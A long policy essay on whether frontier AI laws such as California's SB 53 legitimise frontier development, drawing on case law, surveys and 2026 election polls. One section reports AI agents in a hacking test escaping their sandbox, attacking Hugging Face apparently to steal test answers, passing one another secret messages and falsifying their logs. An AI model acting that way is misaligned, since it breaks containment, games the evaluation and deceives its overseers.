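Companies sometimes argue that they invested in an activity because the law allowed it, so the state should not be free to forbid it later. American courts have mostly rejected this argument, which would give mere permission some of the force of a promise. When Kansas banned making alcohol in the 1880s, a brewer objected that his brewery had been legal when he built it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation, because allowing breweries did not amount to a promise to keep allowing them.

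The Court considered a regulated industry in *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986). Congress had created an insurance scheme for private pensions in 1974. It later found that employers were leaving shared pension plans without paying for the benefits they had promised, so in 1980 it required any employer that left to pay its share of the shortfall. One company, Woodward Sand, owed about $200,000, nearly a quarter of its net worth. Its contracts had limited it to fixed contributions, and it argued that Congress had taken its property without compensation.

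The Court unanimously disagreed (opinion on Justia). It repeated that legislation "is not unlawful solely because it upsets otherwise settled expectations". Private parties cannot use contracts to prevent Congress from regulating a subject. Courts decide whether the government must pay for a regulation's effects by considering its economic impact, its interference with investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. On expectations, the Court observed that employers had ample notice both that Congress regulated pensions and that leaving a plan might cost them more.

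The existing regulation therefore counted against Woodward Sand. A company that enters a regulated field should expect legislators to tighten the rules. By that reasoning, SB 53 weakens a developer's claim to compensation, because it put the industry on notice that California believes frontier models could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre in California and complied with SB 53 for five years when the Legislature bans all training above 10^26 operations. The company can still use the processors to run existing models or train smaller ones, and it could sell the site for $7 billion, so it has lost 30% of the value of one asset. It would have a much better claim if the state had seized the building or used the model weights for itself. Connolly and the brewery case together suggest that California would probably owe the company nothing, though Connolly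 is not an exact match because Congress imposed a debt on employers and did not shut down their business.

German law offers companies more protection where the state has promised something specific. In 2010 parliament allowed the country's reactors to run for about twelve years longer. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it withdrew the extension and fixed a closing date for each reactor. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall brought constitutional complaints. According to OGEL's *Constitutional Court judgement re Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the court's main finding was that the phase-out was largely a reasonable limit on property.

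The companies won on two narrower points. An earlier law had allotted each reactor an amount of electricity it could still produce, and some companies could not use up their allotments before the new closing dates. Companies had also invested in their reactors during the few months the 2010 extension was in force. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2016) gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to adopt new provisions. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in total.

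The judgment did not stop Germany from abandoning nuclear power, and the companies' strongest claims depended on quantities and dates that parliament had set. A safety framework published in California or a disclosure statement filed in New York gives a developer nothing that specific. If a state approved a particular training run and then banned it halfway through, the developer would have a stronger claim for the money it had spent, but no frontier AI law in force or due to take effect in January 2027 provides for such an approval.

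## How companies, officials and critics have used the laws since they passed

No frontier AI law gives developers an official approval to cite, but they can still point to the laws when people ask whether anyone supervises them. A developer that says it follows these laws is claiming compliance. Compliance doesn't show that the developer has a mandate, meaning that the public has decided frontier AI should be developed. Developers who claim only compliance may still benefit if the public thinks they have a mandate.

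Public statements and court filings can show who cites a law, for what purpose and what happens next, but not what would have happened without the law. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) gives an estimate that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 53 evidently did not drive investors away, but they might have invested just as much without it, and the total doesn't show whether any of them invested because the industry looked better supervised.

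### What developers and governors have claimed

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that it would have preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on them. Because the law largely required what Anthropic already did, endorsing it amounted to claiming compliance. Anthropic assumed that development would continue but did not say that California had approved it.

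When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described it as "commonsense guardrails" that would help build public trust while still encouraging innovation. Legislators had already declared in two of the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), that more information and transparency would benefit public trust in AI. Public acceptance was therefore a stated aim of the law, which is direct evidence that its makers hoped for some legitimation. However, the findings connect trust to what people learn about the models, and a developer that has to publish alarming test results may lose trust even when the law is working properly.

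Governor Hochul called New York's law a common benchmark, which was a claim about the quality of the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in July 2025 that they would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Signing the code supports a claim of compliance at most, and Meta's refusal did not make its models unlawful.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it called an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Reuters reported that OpenAI called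 for mandatory national safety rules in September. These proposals would add duties during development, and the August proposals included no power for officials to refuse or stop development.

Journalists disagree about how far OpenAI had changed its position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, reports that it had not. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047, so some coverage may have confused the two bills.

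OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest to claiming a mandate. In an essay that the Los Angeles Times quotes, they compared AI safeguards to seat belts and traffic laws, whose goal "wasn't to stop people from driving". They were arguing that AI belongs among the activities that society has already decided to keep, but in the quoted passages they cited no law or vote that had put it there.

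The clearest use of SB 53 to deflect criticism came from Newsom's office. In September 2026, a reporter asked about the 2024 veto in light of the recent attacks. A spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53, which Newsom had signed to address frontier AI and which "was designed to be updated" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The office was citing the law in response to a complaint about an event that, according to the state's own officials, the law did not cover. But it was defending the governor's record rather than the companies' right to develop models.

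No one claims in these statements that a legislature voted for frontier development. The statements are a handful of public remarks, and companies may speak differently to investors or legislators in private. But a developer that could plausibly claim a democratic mandate would have had good reason to do so in 2026, when critics were asking what right the companies had to proceed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

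In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack when run as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Some of them exploited a software flaw to reach the internet from the isolated test environment, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and that the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

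California was the only state whose frontier AI law was already in force. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the act's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, which rules out the categories for stolen or altered weights and for loss of control. The known damage was also far below the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

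The office's conclusion is easiest to question under the remaining category, which covers a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The test they were taking measured hacking, so one could argue that OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception of its own staff. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. If the office had decided that this category applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after its announcement.

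In 2025, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. That change may have helped to exclude the attack. A broader category covering any serious loss of control would have fitted the events of July much better.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents, were also in force. But they mainly concern models on the European market, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models under test had not been released. The act's definition of a serious incident requires consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until August. Before penalizing OpenAI for failing to report, it would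 have had to decide whether the rules covered the unreleased model and whether the incident met the definition.

The public therefore learned about the attack mainly from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators OpenAI let in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined an 18-day period ending on 13 July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess the company's safeguards or response. According to the complaint that Xinhua summarizes, OpenAI later acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27 of them.

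SB 53 also would have given no official the power to stop the tests, even if the attack had been reportable. When Newsom ordered a review of the law on 18 September, he asked for recommendations on a "kill switch" for emergencies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not require one.

Snow's answer probably weakened any reassurance SB 53 had given people that someone was in control. Senator Wiener said that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that heard from Snow, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In early September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to negotiate an independently verified pact on the pace of development. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies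 to establish safety pact* (2026), they said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. These legislators evidently did not think their laws had brought development under adequate control.

### Enforcement through older law

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A nuisance suit against a frontier developer is therefore no longer hypothetical, though Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, not to end frontier development.

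Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Some of this conduct might also violate SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and misleading statements. But SB 53 provides only for fines in such cases, while a nuisance claim lets a court order changes. Unfair competition law also covers misleading business practices unrelated to catastrophic risk.

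The fines under the older law are much smaller. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so he would need to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could be worth far more.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Coverage of the attack and the lawsuit mentions no penalty under the act. When the state moved against a developer, it relied mainly on legal tools it had before SB 53 passed. This doesn't show that the law has failed, since it has applied for less than a year and some violations may be hard to detect.

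In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI, according to the office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general could still use powers that apply to businesses generally.

Bonta's complaint fits the view that frontier developers have only a bare permission. He writes that they must develop models safely and lawfully "like any business", as if no special authorization protected or constrained them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who objected that the state had singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He listed OpenAI's reports and new safeguards but did not cite SB 53 as a defence in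 the quoted remarks, though OpenAI's lawyers may do so later.

### The case that procedures normalize what they regulate

Frameworks, audits and reports may gradually make frontier development look acceptable, even though no one has claimed that the laws give companies a mandate for it. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed an influential account of how this can happen, using evidence from employment law.

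The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Many responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman traced the spread of these measures in a 1992 study of more than 300 American organizations. She called them symbolic structures because they displayed attention to the law whether or not they changed whom an employer hired or promoted.

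Edelman and several colleagues later analyzed about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated such procedures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without examining whether the procedures worked. Employers had thus helped define what the courts accepted as compliance.

SB 53 resembles this pattern in one respect, because it made companies' own procedures part of the legal standard by which the state judges them. The Legislature found that major developers had already established safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and it required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. The frameworks must also describe how developers take account of "industry-consensus best practices".

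Independent auditors may reproduce the problem if they depend on the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom's advisers have therefore suggested that the state might assign evaluations to auditors itself. The San Francisco Public Press reports that critics consider the whistleblower protections symbolic too, because they exclude most staff, contractors and board members.

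But Edelman's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than critics of frontier AI laws need. Discrimination was already illegal, and the procedures made employers look innocent of it without making discrimination itself look rightful. Similarly, a safety framework might persuade a judge in a lawsuit that a developer took care without persuading anyone that the developer should be building the model. Bonta has not accepted OpenAI's procedures as proof of care, since he alleges that its promises about them were misleading.

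In September 2023, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog told a US Senate subcommittee that transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles were "half measures" that may be necessary but are not enough to control AI. He warned that legislators who rely on them risk accepting the technology as inevitable, and he wanted lawmakers to also consider firm limits and outright bans.

Privacy law provides much of the support for this argument. For decades American companies disclosed their use of personal data in long policies that hardly anyone read, and this clearly did not stop data collection from growing enormously. It is harder to show that disclosure made people accept the collection, because companies had strong commercial reasons to collect data anyway and many users still resent it. Hartzog's case is therefore stronger as a warning that transparency leaves companies' power intact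 than as proof that it legitimizes that power.

In a 2023 article in the journal *Regulation & Governance*, the political scientist Regine Paul examined policy documents and interviewed experts to find out why the European Commission had chosen to regulate AI by level of risk. She concluded that the risk categories helped the Commission create a common market. By banning a few uses and promising tight control of others, the Commission could present European AI as trustworthy and encourage people to buy it.

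Paul's research is good evidence of what the Commission wanted, and its findings fit the AI Act's stated aim of promoting trustworthy AI. It does not measure whether the public was persuaded. It also concerns a strategy built around particular uses of AI, so it is weaker evidence about the rules for general-purpose models that legislators added later.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, argues that the AI Act legitimizes biometric surveillance. The Act bans live facial recognition by the police, with exceptions for purposes such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. EDRi considers the practice incompatible with human rights and says that by setting conditions for it, the EU has made it look acceptable and given governments a template for it.

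EDRi's claim is partly wrong about authorization, because the exceptions do not by themselves allow any police force to use live facial recognition. A member state must first pass its own law, and it may decline. The claim is more plausible about legitimation, since a government that wants such a law can now say that it meets a European standard. EDRi relies mainly on the legal text and on a prediction about how governments will use it. A better test would be to count the national laws that follow and compare the reasons ministers give for them.

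The biometric example is also only partly comparable to frontier development, because the act does not ban training models and then list exceptions to the ban. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would have come closer. If a legislature passed such a ban, developers could present every release as having met the public's standard, although they would also face a real limit.

Laura MacCleery, a policy director at the civil rights organization UnidosUS, is more worried that a weak law will replace stronger ones. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), she criticizes a White House proposal that would displace state AI laws without creating a new regulator. She compares the tactic to those of the tobacco and gun industries, which complained about a patchwork of state rules while seeking federal laws that did little. Such a law could take away states' power to act even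 if it fooled nobody.

### Whether reporting builds the power to refuse

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the main reply to critics who see disclosure laws as a way of avoiding stricter ones. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on the ability to regulate later. Officials who start collecting information early learn what to ask for, how to protect secrets and which experts to hire. An agency with these skills takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have to choose between doing nothing and acting clumsily.

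On this view, a reporting law leaves the decision about frontier development open and helps legislators make it well. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) interpret SB 53 similarly in *Trust but Verify*. They describe a dilemma in which early rules may be ineffective and late ones may leave people exposed, and see the act as a source of evidence for later policy. They expect California to need stronger powers and write that the act should not be the final chapter.

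*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes going beyond reports by giving supervisors the power to demand information and wide discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors could question a company about a particular training run without waiting for an incident that meets a statutory definition. But the article recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, partly because supervisors may have considerable power and little oversight.

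SB 53's findings provide some support for this reply. According to one finding, incident reports will let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if models develop dangerous capabilities. Legislators who wanted only to reassure the public would have had little reason to plan for a response. People sometimes cite another finding, that additional legislation may be needed, but it is weaker support because it refers only to models from smaller companies or behind the frontier.

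Events in California since July also suggest that SB 53 did not satisfy legislators' demand for control. On 18 November Newsom published proposals that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Five days later Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill, and he asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

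The cap would matter most for authorization, because legislators voting on it would have to consider whether to let the state restrict a form of frontier development itself. No enacted American frontier AI law has required them to consider that. An emergency shutdown power would only require them to decide what happens once a model is out of control.

The same events offer less support for the claim that SB 53 built the capacity to act. The attack that prompted the proposals became public without a report under the act, and the state's emergency office thought no report was due. Newsom might have made the same proposals without SB 53. The act may have helped less visibly by giving officials a reason to hire specialists and legislators a statute to amend. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has joined the emergency office since working on it, though others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

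Information also has limited value to an agency that cannot act on it. MacCleery recalls working with Congress, after a series of tyre failures in Ford vehicles, on a database to which carmakers had to report deaths and injuries. The federal regulator that received those reports could already order a recall. California's emergency office receives reports under SB 53 but cannot recall a model or stop its training, so the capacity argument depends on legislators adding that power before the office needs it.

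Winter and Bullock argue against regulating too strictly too soon because regulatory systems are hard to change once established. This point also helps their critics, since a light system can be hard to change for the same reason. Companies adapt to it, officials learn to administer it, and people who want something stronger must explain why the existing law is inadequate. Early regulatory capacity also does not always last. The Biden administration proposed that developers report safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department, but the government abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

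Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty banning frontier AI and a moratorium on data centres, so they don't want governments to build capacity in order to ban development. Their argument still helps someone who might want a ban later, since a government can't enforce one without knowing who is training what. The names and addresses that New York will collect are more useful for enforcing a ban than for judging whether a model is safe.

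### Observations that would favour each side

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the emergency office to publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. If the office keeps to its view of the Hugging Face attack, the first report may omit the most serious AI incident of 2026. If officials or companies then cited a short report as proof that frontier development was safe, critics would have a clear example of the law being used to legitimize that development. If legislators cited the omission as a reason to widen the definition of a critical safety incident, that would support the view that the law helps the state learn.

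Bonta's lawsuit is another test of Edelman's theory, which predicts that OpenAI will present its framework and disclosures as evidence of reasonable care, and that a judge may accept them without asking how well they worked. If the judge examines what OpenAI's monitoring detected in May and June, that would be a reason to doubt the prediction.

Even if Newsom's bill passes, supporters of the capacity argument will need to show that SB 53 contributed to it, because a widely publicized attack can lead to a law on its own. They would have better evidence if officials learned of a danger from a confidential risk summary or a whistleblower's report before the public knew, and used that information to stop a model or to persuade legislators to let them stop it. The bill's defeat would support the critics if the members who voted against it said that SB 53 already dealt with the problem, but much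 less if they said they feared losing the companies to Texas.

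## Surveys, experiments and elections: what the public has agreed to

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but far fewer have told pollsters that they want companies to develop its most advanced forms. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not offer stopping development as an answer, so people who wanted that probably chose the rules, along with people who wanted careful progress.

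For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults in August 2024 whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21% said too far. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the 58% could include both people who want a ban and people who want a shorter deadline for incident reports.

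### Wanting rules and wanting the models

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked about development more directly. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent favoured fast development without regulation, and 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI.

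The institute has a stake in these results. In the same month, it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. A sponsor with a different view might have got different numbers by asking about curing diseases or keeping ahead of China. Even so, the survey partly supports Garrison Lovely's prediction that voters would reject building the technology. The 64% combines people who would refuse permanently with people who would accept development after proof of safety. The second group wants something like Marlow's revised statute, which forbids training until an official approves it.

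In a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, conducted in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Fewer, 60%, would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. In an EU Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84% of respondents said AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. That is weak evidence of whether Europeans want frontier models. All these surveys were conducted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinion may have changed since.

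Consider two questions that a pollster might put to the same person:

- Should companies that train the most powerful AI models have to report serious incidents to the government?
- Should companies be allowed to train those models?

Someone can want AI regulated and still oppose its development, and many people seem to hold both views. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% wanted robust regulation and 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built. These shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents gave both answers. A politician who cited the 73% as support for development would be counting many people who want to delay or prevent some of it.

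The 64% also does not overrule any law. Suppose Marlow enacts its approval requirement and a poll the following week finds that 60% of residents oppose all frontier training. The approvals are still valid, because the statute's authority comes from an elected legislature following its constitution rather than from its popularity. Residents can vote the legislators out and have the statute repealed. Until then, the poll is a reason for legislators to reconsider, and perhaps a reason to doubt that they represented voters well. Legislators are also supposed to weigh the consequences, hear the other side and take responsibility for the result, which poll respondents don't have to do.

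### What experiments show about regulation and acceptance

Surveys of this kind cannot show whether the frontier AI laws have made development more acceptable, because they do not measure what respondents would think without the laws. One alternative is to ask people to predict their own reactions. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people in the UK by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This is some evidence that regulation could legitimize AI. But people often predict their reactions badly, and many respondents may have imagined much stricter laws than SB 53.

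Experiments avoid the need for prediction. Researchers tell some participants that a product has been certified and compare their answers with answers given without that information. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more, and found that labels raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. But *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution.

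If the second result applied to statutes, a frontier AI law would mainly reassure people who already trust the government that enacted it. That could limit how much it reassures people in the United States. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

Research on medicines shows that people can read too much into an official decision. In 2011 the physicians Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz reported on a survey of 2,944 American adults, in which 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs and a quarter wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. People who overestimate a real approval might also mistake a reporting duty for an approval, but the drug study did not test that. The label experiments are also limited because they concern products that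 participants might use, and someone can trust a certified chatbot but still object to its maker training a more powerful model.

In a 2017 article about the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck distinguished personal attitudes, meaning what people themselves think, from perceived norms, meaning what people believe others think. Before the Court ruled in June 2015, they told some participants in an experiment that a favourable ruling was likely. Those participants became more supportive of same-sex marriage and also thought that other Americans were more supportive.

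Tankard and Paluck then followed 1,063 people through five surveys before and after the actual ruling. Participants came to believe that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. A separate data set, with different people in each round, showed the same pattern. The real event is the better guide to how the public reacts to news, although other things that happened that summer could have contributed to the change.

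A frontier AI law might likewise leave opponents of development as opposed as before but convince them that everyone else has accepted it. This could matter politically, because people who think they are alone are less likely to write to a legislator or join a campaign. But the Court had decided the question participants were asked about, whether same-sex couples may marry. SB 53 has no provision on whether companies may train frontier models, so it should have a weaker effect unless people misunderstand it.

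### A test of a frontier AI statute

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about a frontier AI statute makes people more willing to accept frontier development. One could do so by assigning adults at random to four groups. Everyone would read the same short description of a company training a model more powerful than any before it. The description would then end differently for each group:

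| Group | What participants read about the law |
|---|---|
| No law | A passage of similar length about the company's offices |
| Reporting law | State law requires the company to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. |
| Reporting law, explained | The same, plus a sentence saying that no official has approved the training or can stop it under this law |
| Approval law | State law forbids the training until a public office approves it, and the office has done so. |

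Participants would then rate from 0 to 100 how acceptable it is for the company to train the model. They would also estimate what percentage of people in their state find it acceptable, and say whether they think the state has approved the training. The first two questions separate attitudes from perceived norms, as Tankard and Paluck did. The third tests whether people have mistaken a duty to report for permission.

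Suppose average acceptance is 40 with no law, 48 with the reporting law, and 40 when the reporting law is explained. The law would have legitimized the training, but only because participants assumed someone had approved it. If acceptance stayed at 48 after the explanation, people would apparently value disclosure for its own sake, and critics would have less reason to call the effect misleading. Acceptance could also fall below 40 with the reporting law, because a duty to report catastrophes reminds people that they are possible.

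The experiment would need about 490 people in each group, or nearly 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups if ratings had a standard deviation of 28 points. Researchers should also question participants again a month later, since an effect that lasts only a few minutes would hardly matter to politics. Outside the laboratory, they could survey residents of New York and Illinois before and after those states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and compare them with people in states without such a law.

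### What voters told the exit pollsters

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC News' exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Because the two groups together make up more than half of voters, Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, though they think it is unclear what form the effort will take.

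Press accounts differ on the question's wording. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and Lau and colleagues say voters rated "AI and data centers". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says they rated "AI data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses the same phrase for its own exit poll. If the question said "AI data centers", voters were asked about buildings, not AI policy as a whole. A voter who likes chatbots but fears a higher electricity bill could truthfully have answered "crucial".

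The CBS figure, also over half, is probably not independent confirmation. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that the research company SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of large media organizations, which a year earlier included both CBS and NBC (CBS News, 2025). ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists about 79,500 respondents for most questions, so chance error in the national figures should be very small, and the problem is instead what the question measured.

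Pollsters who asked voters to choose a single issue got far lower numbers. In an October NBC poll cited by Reason, 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as their top issue and 4% put it in their top two. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

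Both sets of numbers can be right, because voters who rate issues separately can call several of them major, while voters who must pick one cannot express a strong second concern. Asianet Newsable reports that nearly nine in ten voters rated the cost of living as crucial or major. Reason argues that anger about data centres also feeds the anger about prices, since people blame the facilities for their electricity bills. Some lists of issues leave out AI. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* gives six options from an SSRS question about the country's top issue, and AI is not among them.

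In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, taken in the five days before the 2026 US midterm elections, 42 percent of registered voters said that limiting the construction of data centres for AI was very important or the most important issue (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026). Data centres seem to have mattered to many voters but decided few votes.

### Why people oppose data centres

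In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an earlier survey of 1,000 American adults, conducted in August, in which 65% were opposed. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

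These answers suggest that most people object to data centres because they use a lot of water and power nearby. But CBS News found that the voters opposed to a local data centre were those who expect AI to do more harm than good, while those who expect it to help society were more open to one. People may mention water because it is the most concrete objection. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. If so, it is difficult to tell from voters' opinions of data centres which of those debates they have settled, and few people who worry about jobs, prices or billionaires are likely to have formed a view on training above 10^26 operations.

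Voters in some places did make binding decisions. Mills reports that, of 41 local ballot measures, voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. They also rejected the remaining measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, which would have required extra review of data centres and other developments. Free Press Journal reports that the measures included bans, moratoriums, limits on energy use and advisory votes.

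The binding measures come closer than any frontier AI statute to a public vote on whether something should be built, and a town that controls its land can block construction. But voters were deciding on data centers, many of which store photographs or stream films, and a developer turned away by one town can train the same model in another. A vote against a measure that would have helped construction decides even less, because it leaves the existing rules in place.

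### Why winning candidates have no clear mandate

The results for candidates are harder to interpret because each candidate takes positions on many issues. Suppose a candidate in a district of 100 voters promises lower prices and a ban on training frontier models, and wins by 58 votes to 42. Of her 58 voters, 20 want the ban and 38 oppose it but care more about prices. Of her opponent's 42 voters, 15 want the ban and 27 oppose it. She won on a platform that included the ban, although 65 of the 100 voters oppose it. A candidate who opposed the ban could likewise win in a district where most voters wanted one.

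CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates in November, even though the party's leader supported the construction. According to Scripps News, 88% of people who voted for a Democrat for the House opposed a local data centre, but fewer than three in ten called the issue crucial. About half of these Democratic voters thought neither party could handle AI better, so it would be odd to say that they had given Democrats clear instructions on it.

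The candidates' positions had also moved closer together. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centre construction and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had already said that the state would stop issuing new permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report that she attacked his policy as a pause in name only. Texans who wanted construction to stop could therefore have voted for either candidate, depending on whom they believed. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It relies on an analysis posted on social media and suggests that the similarity between candidates' positions could explain the result.

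Opposition to President Trump complicates matters further. About four in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Some of them surely disliked his support for data centres, but they also had the economy, corruption and a war with Iran to consider. The survey researchers in Talking Points Memo tried to isolate the issue statistically, and found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. That is evidence of a connection, but a general distrust of large companies could have produced both the opposition to data centres and the plans to vote Democratic.

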